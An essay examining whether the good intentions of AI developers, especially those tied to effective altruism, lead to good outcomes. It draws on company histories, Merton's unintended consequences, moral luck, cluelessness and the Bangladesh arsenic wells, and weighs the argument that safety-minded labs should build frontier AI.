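# Do the good intentions of AI developers produce good outcomes? The record of the AI companies and the critique of effective altruism

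## Effective altruism, the AI companies and the question

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas for using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. Its followers first applied it to global poverty. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The group began with 23 members and had more than 11,000 by 2026. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* defines effective altruism as working out how limited resources can do the most good and then acting on the answer.

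The ideas behind effective altruism are older than its name. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim on our help as a neighbour's child. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which rates charities using techniques the two had learned at a hedge fund. The name dates from 2011, when Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, voted on what to call their joint umbrella organisation.

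Large donors followed, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple set out to give away most of their fortune and took advice from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2016, its first year of large-scale giving, Open Philanthropy recommended over $100 million in grants, not counting the couple's gifts to GiveWell's top charities.

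### From global poverty to AI

The method can be applied to problems other than poverty. Effective altruists often compare problems by importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how far extra resources would go towards one) and neglectedness (how little others already spend). Looking for neglected problems, in particular, leads them to unusual subjects. According to an introduction on the movement's own forum, also titled *What is effective altruism?*, people in the movement often end up on issues that "seem counterintuitive, obscure or exaggerated". AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, is one example. Starting a company was also already a respectable way to do good within the movement. The same introduction lists among the movement's successes Wave, a money-transfer technology company founded by effective altruists, which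 has saved its users in Senegal hundreds of millions of dollars in fees.

Impartiality also gives effective altruists a reason to focus on AI. If distance in space makes no moral difference, perhaps distance in time makes none either. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. If N people would live in the future, an action that lowers the probability of human extinction by p saves pN lives in expectation. Since N could be enormous, even a tiny p can outweigh a guaranteed benefit to people alive now. This is why longtermists are interested in existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. But someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a couple of decades can fear them on behalf of people already born, without accepting longtermism.

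Effective altruists also became interested in AI through people they knew. By the end of the 2000s a separate circle had formed around the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the forum LessWrong. Its members were already writing about machines that would surpass human intelligence, and over the following years they partly merged with the groups focused on charity.

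Much of the early work on AI safety came out of that circle. AI safety covers research and policy to prevent severe harm from AI systems, especially loss of human control. AI ethics is a separate field with its own community and history. Its researchers study discrimination, labour abuse, surveillance and concentrated power, and many distrust the priorities of the safety field and its funders.

### Three companies and their first money

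Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010, before the name "effective altruism" existed. Their goal was to create a general-purpose AI that could be useful for almost anything. Legg was the founder closest to the circle around LessWrong. TIME recounts that in a 2011 interview on that site, he gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He also ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He guessed that the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50, and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He saw a chicken-and-egg problem in whether safety work had to come before capability, since people could hardly make a system safe before they understood what it was. He also worried that if the mainstream took notice late, companies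 and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

The same circle led DeepMind to its first investor. A *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* recounts that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for believers in superhuman AI, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, who introduced them both to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. A conversation about bishops and knights at a party won Thiel over, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to work on existential risk, invested in two later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Elon Musk also invested. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million.

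OpenAI began as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. OpenAI (2015) announced that its goal was to develop AI for the good of everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders reasoned that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading laboratory able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Sam Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Greg Brockman was chief technology officer and Ilya Sutskever directed research. A group of donors that included Altman, Musk, Thiel and Amazon Web Services committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Nonprofit Quarterly (2015) noted that Musk had already described AI as perhaps the "biggest existential threat to mankind".

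The founders also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", a phrase that both Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reproduced. Spreading a powerful technology widely may turn out to be incompatible with keeping it safe, and OpenAI's first large effective altruist funder initially disagreed with it on this point.

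### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

That funder was Open Philanthropy, which in March 2017 recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million, or $10 million a year for three years. It explained why in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). The grant bought no equity. Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good, but it recommended the grant because of the partnership.

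Open Philanthropy argued that very few organisations outside academia and government were explicitly working towards transformative AI, employed top researchers and were advancing the state of the art. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. A close relationship with one of them would make room for technical safety research, lend the subject legitimacy and help shape later policy discussions. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence events far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Because nobody can plan well a decade or more ahead, a position inside an important organisation was more valuable than any single line of research. Open Philanthropy added that it was usually prepared to risk large sums on projects that were unlikely to succeed if the benefits would be big enough.

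Open Philanthropy thought that distributing AI broadly might reduce risk or increase it, for instance if institutions had to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had said it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons. Open Philanthropy no longer saw any clear disagreement with OpenAI on this, though it expected there might be some in future.

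The $30 million was a huge sum by the standards of the field. In the same month, Open Philanthropy recommended about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). That October, MIRI got $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. OpenAI, whose main activity was advancing AI, therefore received eight times as much as MIRI and about fifteen times as much as the Future of Humanity Institute, both research groups devoted to the dangers. However, the $30 million was 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's first donors had pledged.

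Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hoffman soon criticized the grant in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, describing it as the purchase of a board seat. He thought that OpenAI's work probably had little to do with superintelligence and that, if so, presenting it as a path to safe superintelligence would draw attention and funding away from the groups studying the problem directly.

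### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021 after leaving OpenAI, where he had been vice-president of research and she had been vice-president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that at least nine colleagues went with them. Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" that would make large AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust. Dario Amodei's stated goal included capability from the start. He wanted research that would make AI more powerful, more dependable and useful for a wider range of tasks, and he wanted the public to gain from its use.

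Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a major funder of effective altruist organisations, led the second, of $580 million, in 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 staff. FTX went bankrupt that November. Donors to effective altruist causes therefore led both of Anthropic's first two rounds, which was not the case at DeepMind or OpenAI.

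Many of the people in this history were never effective altruists. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind before the movement had its name. OpenAI's initial backers were mostly technology investors and companies, and effective altruist money came 15 months after the launch. Musk spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2015 and later described MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* as "a close match for my philosophy", but he never joined the movement. Of the three companies, Anthropic has the closest ties to it. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, but Daniela Amodei, who is married to Karnofsky, has told *Wired* that she does not identify with the term. The movement's larger contribution may have been staff. Many of its adherents went to work at all three companies, especially on safety, as Forlini (2026) describes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’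 went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The companies' record is therefore only partial evidence about effective altruism, and Anthropic's is stronger evidence than DeepMind's.

### Sincerity, judgement and control

People who argue about the good intentions of AI developers tend to conflate three questions: whether the founders were sincere, whether they judged the consequences of their actions well, and whether they could control what they built. A sincere founder can misjudge the effects, or foresee them correctly and then lose the power to act on that knowledge, and an insincere founder might do some good by accident.

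Sincerity is the hardest to establish from outside. Public mission statements are weak evidence, because a cynic would write the same ones. Private correspondence is better, and so is conduct when a principle costs money. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and profiting from it, and that OpenAI replied that nobody had ever promised to keep it a non-profit. In May 2026 the jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding. The jurors thereby avoided the central questions of the case, as Michigan Public (2026) observed, so the verdict doesn't support either side's account of the founders' motives. People also drop commitments they once meant, so abandoned founding promises, at OpenAI and elsewhere, are ambiguous evidence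 on sincerity unless one also knows how and why the companies dropped them.

Judging actions by their consequences means estimating their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened because someone acted and what would have happened otherwise. The main evidence is whether safety-minded founders and funders made powerful AI arrive sooner, and what the safety research they paid for achieved. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it expected OpenAI to become extraordinarily important if AI progressed quickly, and by the time of the trial the company was valued at $852 billion. But the grant also assumed that closeness to OpenAI would lower the risk. Being right about OpenAI's importance doesn't make that second assumption true, and it makes the consequences worse if the assumption was false.

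Control covers both the organisation and the technology. The evidence comes from how boards, trusts and voluntary safety policies fared under pressure from investors, rivals and governments, and from how far developers can steer the systems themselves. The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*, another review of Mallaby's book, describes every governance experiment in the book as a failure, from a review panel at DeepMind's health division to OpenAI's non-profit board. That is one reviewer's verdict on one book, and the individual cases need checking. Karnofsky's board seat was also a means of control, and Open Philanthropy set a fair test for it in advance, asking whether the partnership had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

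The main camps in the debate disagree about different questions on this list. Defenders of safety-minded developers take their sincerity as given and argue that their judgement was sound, because others would have built advanced AI anyway and it is better to have careful people at the front. A second camp also grants the sincerity, but thinks competition for money, talent and computing power takes control away from those nominally in charge. Philosophical critics of effective altruism fault its judgement, above all its readiness to stake a great deal on calculations about a speculative future. Many AI ethics researchers would object even if the founders had been sincere, far-sighted and fully in control, because a small and wealthy group had no mandate to choose which harms matter. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, think the caution itself does the damage. In September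 2026 the US Department of War took up a version of that complaint with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", which Forlini quotes.

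## Why good intentions and good results come apart

People who set out to do good have caused harm in many fields, and scholars wrote about this long before AI companies existed. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), identifying five reasons why deliberate acts so often have effects that the actor didn't foresee. He also pointed out that unforeseen effects may be welcome.

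### Merton's five sources

Ignorance is the most obvious reason good intentions can lead to bad results. Around 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons because they wanted a refrigerant that wouldn't poison people or catch fire. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland didn't work out until 1974 that these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Merton added that finding things out takes time and effort, so people often act while aware that they don't know enough.

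In cases of error, the actor reasons badly despite having the relevant facts or being able to get them easily. Merton thought a common error was to assume that what worked before will work again. In 1935, after favourable reports from Puerto Rico, Australian entomologists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across northern Australia.

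Merton called another source the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the intended result so badly that they don't consider what else the act will do. Midgley is an example of this too. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Public health experts warned during the 1920s against spreading lead through city streets, but the manufacturers sold leaded petrol anyway.

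People may also act on basic values that make consequences seem irrelevant. In an example Merton took from Max Weber, Protestants who worked hard and lived plainly out of religious duty grew rich, and their wealth then led them to live less plainly. Effective altruists should be less prone to this than most people because they judge actions largely by their consequences, but that gives them no special protection against the other four causes.

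Finally, a public prediction can change what it predicts. Marx forecast that workers would become poorer as wealth became concentrated. In Merton's account, socialists who spread this message helped workers to organise, and collective bargaining then slowed the trend. In 1948 Merton described the opposite case, in which a false rumour that a bank is insolvent causes a run that makes it insolvent. Warnings about AI could have either effect. They might help prevent harm by making people careful, or contribute to it by persuading investors and governments that the technology is worth racing for.

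Merton's list deals mostly with one actor at a time. Competition adds another problem, because an actor who would prefer to be careful may lose to one who isn't.

### Right at the time and best in the end

If unforeseen effects are this common, a bad result doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Philosophers therefore distinguish two senses in which one act can be better than another. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defines them for the part of ethics that concerns consequences. An act is objectively better than an alternative if its actual consequences are better, and subjectively better if its expected value is higher. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives it.

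In 1991 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in which the two senses conflict. A doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve most of it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which. Suppose a full cure is worth 100, partial relief 80 and death −1,000. Drugs B and C then each have an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × (−1,000) = −450, compared with 80 for A. The doctor should prescribe A, even though she knows it won't give the best result.

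The choice of probabilities also matters. Greaves notes that one could use those the evidence supports rather than those the agent holds. A founder who has convinced himself that his company is certain to make the world safer acts rightly by his own probabilities, but he may be reckless by those the evidence supports.

In practice people judge each other by results as well as intentions. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed this as "moral luck" in a pair of 1976 papers. Nagel compared two drunk drivers who both swerve onto the pavement. One hits nobody and the other kills a pedestrian. We blame the second far more, although the drivers differ only in whether someone happened to be standing there. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. He thought that only success could justify the choice, and the painter can't know beforehand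 whether he will succeed.

Nagel argued that if the American Revolution had failed and led to worse repression, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what they had brought on their compatriots. Founding a company to build a dangerous technology safely is a similar gamble.

Some philosophers, including Norvin Richards, reply that results matter mainly as evidence. We rarely know how careful a driver was, and a death suggests that he wasn't careful. If we knew that two drivers had been equally careless, we should blame them equally, even if only one of them killed someone. On this view, I don't think luck has to change what people deserve; it changes what others can tell about them. A single disaster is then weak evidence of bad judgement, and a series is much stronger evidence.

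### Can a good intention guide anything?

Expected value helps only if an agent knows something about the likely consequences of an action. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that we know almost nothing about most of an action's consequences. In his example, a bandit in what is now southern Germany spared a woman's life about two thousand years ago, and she became an ancestor of Hitler.

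Trivial acts can have equally large effects. Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others in turn. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, leads a different life and has different descendants. The effects therefore grow over time, whereas the philosopher J. J. C. Smart had supposed that they die away like ripples on a pond.

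An act's unforeseeable effects don't cancel out. Suppose an act does one unit of foreseeable good and also sets off 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit. The total of these effects is a random walk, so its average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. Here that distance is about 80 units, and the probability that the act does more good than harm overall is only about 50.4 per cent. Greaves accepts the implication that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act is objectively better than another.

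She denies that this should stop us from choosing. Helping the old lady might lead to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her might do the same, for parallel reasons. If both choices are equally likely to have that result, the possibility adds nothing to the difference in expected value between them. In the example with 10,000 effects, the expected value of the act is still exactly one unit.

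Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The rule can give contradictory answers. When all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the probability of red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if we list every colour. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the rule must be sound, because people need it to reason about coin tosses and interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between these simple cases and harder ones, and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

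Greaves calls the harder cases complex cluelessness. In these cases, there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects, specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and people disagree about whether that is good in the long run. Foreign funding for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

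Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI raised the same problem. The partnership might make AI safer or advance a dangerous technology, and a funder can sincerely want to reduce the risk without knowing how to weigh these two possibilities.

Greaves tentatively suggests that in such cases a rational person should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Acting may be better on some probabilities in the range and holding back better on others, so it may be indeterminate which choice is permissible. But she doubts that the problem is as deep as it feels, since decisions about going to war, raising taxes or having children have the same structure, and most people make them without despair. Dorsey (2012) argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that cluelessness should trouble people who judge acts by consequences no more than general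 scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world.

Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) offers the most practical reply. It argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the effects of a single act. Someone with good intentions can then choose strategies with a good record. This is harder for AI developers because few people have tried anything similar, so the record is short.

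### The tube wells of Bangladesh

In the 1970s diarrhoea killed up to 36 of every 1,000 babies born in Bangladesh, according to *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* (Wu, van Geen and colleagues, 2011). Many families drank from ponds full of bacteria. UNICEF worked with the government to install tube wells, narrow pipes with a hand pump that draw cleaner water from underground. According to *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019), 8.6 million shallow wells were built between the 1970s and the 1990s, with funding from the government, UNICEF, the World Bank and many others. At least 94 per cent of rural Bangladeshis switched to groundwater.

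Much of that groundwater contained natural arsenic, which can cause skin lesions, heart disease and cancer. Smith, Lingas and Rahman explain in *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (2000) that standard water tests at the time didn't check for it. In 1998 the British Geological Survey found that 35 per cent of 2,022 samples exceeded the national limit of 50 micrograms per litre, itself five times the World Health Organization's recommended maximum.

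Estimates of how many people drank such water vary:

| Estimate | Above the national limit | Above the WHO level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British Geological Survey, 1998, as reported by Smith and colleagues | 21 million | about 42 million |
| Caldwell, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Access to Drinking-water and Arsenicosis in Bangladesh* | 35 million | 57 million |
| *Groundwater arsenic and education attainment in Bangladesh*, for 2012–2013 | 20 million | 40 million |

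Smith and colleagues also give a range of 35 to 77 million, out of a population of 125 million, but this includes everyone in regions where some wells contained too much arsenic.

The number of deaths is harder to establish. Columbia Public Health's *One in Five Deaths in Bangladesh Linked to Arsenic* bases its estimate on a study that followed adults in one district. Buchmann and colleagues think the estimate is too high, because the villages with clean wells in that district were also richer. They also found no measurable effect of arsenic on life expectancy in their own data. Later evidence suggests serious harm. Columbia University's *25 Years of Research* (2025) reports that people who stopped drinking high-arsenic water for at least a decade died at half the rate of those who continued. People who switched may differ in other ways, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of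 such a large gap.

The benefits of the wells are also in dispute. Infant deaths from diarrhoea fell from 36 to 13 per 1,000 births, and people often credit the wells. Wu and colleagues think the fall probably had several causes, especially oral rehydration salts, a cheap treatment for diarrhoea. Caldwell and colleagues cite an international review which found that safe drinking water alone reduced mortality by about 21 per cent. If the same were true of diarrhoea deaths in Bangladesh, the wells would have saved seven or eight babies per 1,000 births, about a third of the fall.

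The best evidence that the wells protected children comes from the campaign to abandon them. From 1999 the government and its donors tested about five million wells, painted the unsafe ones red and urged households to stop drinking from them. Buchmann and colleagues compared neighbours in the same villages, some with high-arsenic wells and some without. Before the campaign, child mortality was almost identical in the two groups. Afterwards it was 46 per cent higher in the households with high-arsenic wells, except where deep wells nearby offered a safe alternative. The wells had unintentionally exposed people to arsenic, and the campaign to correct this apparently increased child deaths.

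Ignorance explains the original mistake, since arsenic wasn't a recognised problem in water supplies when UNICEF began, but it explains the later years less well. A doctor in Calcutta identified the first cases of arsenic poisoning in neighbouring West Bengal in 1983, and by 1987 he and his colleagues had seen patients from Bangladesh. Yet nobody confirmed arsenic in a Bangladeshi well until 1993. By then the failure looks more like Merton's error, the assumption that wells which had seemed safe would stay safe. Immediate interest probably contributed too, because diarrhoea killed children quickly and arsenic takes years to cause disease.

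Sinking the wells in the 1970s was therefore reasonable on the evidence, but failing to test them in the late 1980s was much less so. Whether the programme did more harm than good remains uncertain, because the alternative for many families was pond water. But the programme could have been better, since earlier testing would have let many families share a neighbour's safe well. Caldwell and colleagues report that 73 per cent of shallow wells met the national limit, and Buchmann and colleagues cite an estimate that 88 per cent of unsafe wells were within 100 metres of a safe one.

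### Good results without good intentions

Adam Smith made the converse point in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). We get our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because they profit from selling it. A merchant who seeks only his own gain may be "led by an invisible hand" to benefit society, and Smith said he had seen little good done by people who "affected to trade for the public good". His argument works best when customers can judge what they are buying and the sale harms nobody else.

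During the 1980s, private firms took over much of the well-building in Bangladesh from UNICEF and installed millions more wells. By 2000, three out of four wells were privately owned. The firms' wells gave families the same convenient water as UNICEF's, with the same arsenic in it. Customers couldn't taste the arsenic, so sellers had no commercial reason to look for it, and UNICEF's concern for children hadn't led it to look either.

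### What "reliably" has to mean

A single success or failure can't show whether good intentions reliably lead to good results, because nobody produces good results every time. A fairer test is whether people with good intentions produce better results, on average, than comparable people without them. For AI, that means comparing safety-minded developers with others who had similar technology, money and opportunities.

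Such a comparison needs evidence of what people intended before they knew the outcome. Merton warned against explanations given afterwards, like that of a rider who falls off a horse and says he was only dismounting. The comparison also has to include effects on everyone else. A careful company might lead its rivals to adopt the same precautions, and the companies would then look alike even though the good intention had worked. Or it might be safer than its rivals but make all of them move faster, so that it looked good in the comparison although the world was worse off. One therefore also has to estimate what would have happened without the careful company.

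Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so luck could easily hide the effect of their founders' motives. Samples are far larger in fields where charities and businesses do the same work, such as hospital and nursing home care.

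## The case for safety-minded people building advanced AI

Many of the people who build advanced AI think it could be catastrophic, but argue that leaving the work to others would be worse. Anthropic calls its existence "a calculated bet" in a passage that Lawfare quotes. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the front than with others there.

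The argument has four premises: powerful AI will be built whether or not safety-minded people take part; some safety research needs the most capable models; leading developers shape the industry's norms, laws and research; and a careful developer among the leaders takes the place of a less careful one.

### The premises in their holders' terms

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company held back, he argued, others would get there "nearly as fast", and authoritarian states would carry on even if every company in the democracies held back.

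*Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why Anthropic wants to study the most capable models. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how well these methods work as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. As an early compromise, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only when the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed.

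Anthropic says it can influence other AI companies through a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices push its rivals to match them. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, many job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists can exert similar pressure.

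Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it funded OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2025 and defended the choice that July in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten. But he thought a competitive company could still reduce the danger by inventing safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, making responsibility an advantage in hiring, and telling the world how powerful models behave.

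Karnofsky's model for cheap measures was a campaign for cage-free eggs that Open Philanthropy had funded. Food companies quickly pledged to switch because switching cost them little and even ten protesters were bad publicity. He estimates that they have kept half of those pledges, maybe more. He also told Wiblin that he isn't neutral, because his marriage to Daniela Amodei gives him a large financial stake in Anthropic. He would have had the same stake if he had taken a non-profit job.

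Karnofsky imagines what would happen if everyone who shares his fears refused any involvement with AI companies. He expects that AI would slow down slightly, because some talented people would no longer be working on it, and that the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slower pace, but he thinks the world would be worse off overall.

### Carlsmith's letter

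Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying risks from AI, applied these arguments to his own career. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help design the document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should think and behave.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he is "less sure than I'd like to be". A leading company can publish safety research on the newest models, demonstrate the models' dangerous behaviour and support regulation or a pause. He thinks this outweighs Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. But he distrusts any story in which the company does such things even when they would cripple its business. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's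 staff would be doing instead.

Carlsmith doesn't think a company's overall effect settles what an individual should do. Employees tend to strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so working for a harmful company is harmful by default. But a safety researcher's own work may counteract that harm, and he thinks some people he knows at companies he considers worse than Anthropic are right to work there.

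He also responds to the argument that people who want to restrain AI should work outside the companies. Restraint mostly buys time, he says, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. He concedes that Anthropic already employs a worrying share of the field's safety talent and that he is adding to it. He negotiated the freedom to write publicly about AI and needs company approval only to write about his work there. He plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value, but he admits that money and colleagues may still distort his views.

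Carlsmith makes unusually large concessions in the letter. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he sees a serious chance that Anthropic plays an important part. He thinks no developer has an adequate plan, and that the existing plan is to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem for us. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk, so he sees only one viable reason to try to build superintelligence, which is that someone else will build it otherwise. He believes a wiser and better-coordinated world would forbid every company from trying. He also thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He doesn't specify what should trigger that decision.

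With those concessions, Carlsmith's case depends almost entirely on what other developers would do.

### The argument as a sum

The whole case is a claim about a net change in risk:

net change in risk = A − I − D

A safety-minded AI company adds risk by making powerful AI arrive sooner. It removes risk by influencing other developers and governments, and by displacing a worse developer. The company makes the world safer if it removes more risk than it adds.

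An example with invented numbers shows how the terms combine. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20 per cent without the company. The company brings powerful AI forward by a year, and each lost year of preparation adds 2 percentage points, so A is 2. Its research and example reduce the risk from everyone else by 1.5 points, so I is 1.5. It also has a 20 per cent chance of building the decisive system in place of a less careful rival, and its system would be 5 points less likely to cause a catastrophe, so D is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The net change is 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the risk falls from 20 to 19.5 per cent.

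| Invented case | A | I | D | Net change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting assumptions | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| The company speeds up AI by 18 months instead of 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| The company influences others half as much | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Competition leaves the company only 2 points safer than its rival | 2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Others would have caused most of the speed-up anyway | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −2 |
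| Nobody can make the most capable systems safe | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

The last row corresponds to a pessimistic scenario in Anthropic's *Core views*. In that scenario, a careful developer is no safer than a careless one and can do good mainly by raising the alarm. Anthropic warned that this scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

Changing the acceleration by six months is enough to reverse the answer in this example, and nobody can measure half a percentage point of risk. If the catastrophe killed everyone, half a point would mean 40 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. Two sincere people with slightly different guesses can therefore reach opposite conclusions, each believing that millions of lives depend on the choice. This is a clear case of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness.

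The terms also rise and fall together. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that leading accelerates the whole field, but he adds that a company slightly behind keeps some of its influence. If dropping back halved A and D but cut I by only a fifth, the sum would be 1 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.7, which is better than the sum for leading. The argument for taking part therefore doesn't necessarily justify trying to be first.

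### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

The claim that somebody will build powerful AI eventually is fairly safe, but it does little to support the argument. The sum works only if others would build it almost as soon, because only then is A small. In his January essay, Amodei went further and claimed that no agreement could slow everyone down by much.

Events later in 2026 weakened that claim. In June, Anthropic said that the ability to slow global AI development would "likely be a good thing" (To Vima). In September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Other major developers backed him, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, but backing an essay is easier than slowing down. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing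 for acceleration. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had already given a slowdown "zero chance" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, partly because he thought Elon Musk would never agree to one. Amodei still describes a full stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Some critics think the companies helped to create the race that they call inevitable. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that "it's their fault", because they stalled regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* similarly criticizes Amodei's view of geopolitics, arguing that Americans make international law ineffective by treating it as if it already were. AI Futures Project's *How to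 pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

In Merton's bank run, a small depositor who hears the rumour is right to withdraw her money. A new AI company could likewise treat the race as a fact. By 2026, Anthropic was more like a large depositor whose public statements influence what everyone else does, so it had less of an excuse to do the same.

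Karnofsky and Carlsmith answer a related charge, that joining the race is like defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, all the players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Karnofsky denies that AI development is like this. He says many developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. Carlsmith agrees that one company's restraint can't sway people who plan to race regardless.

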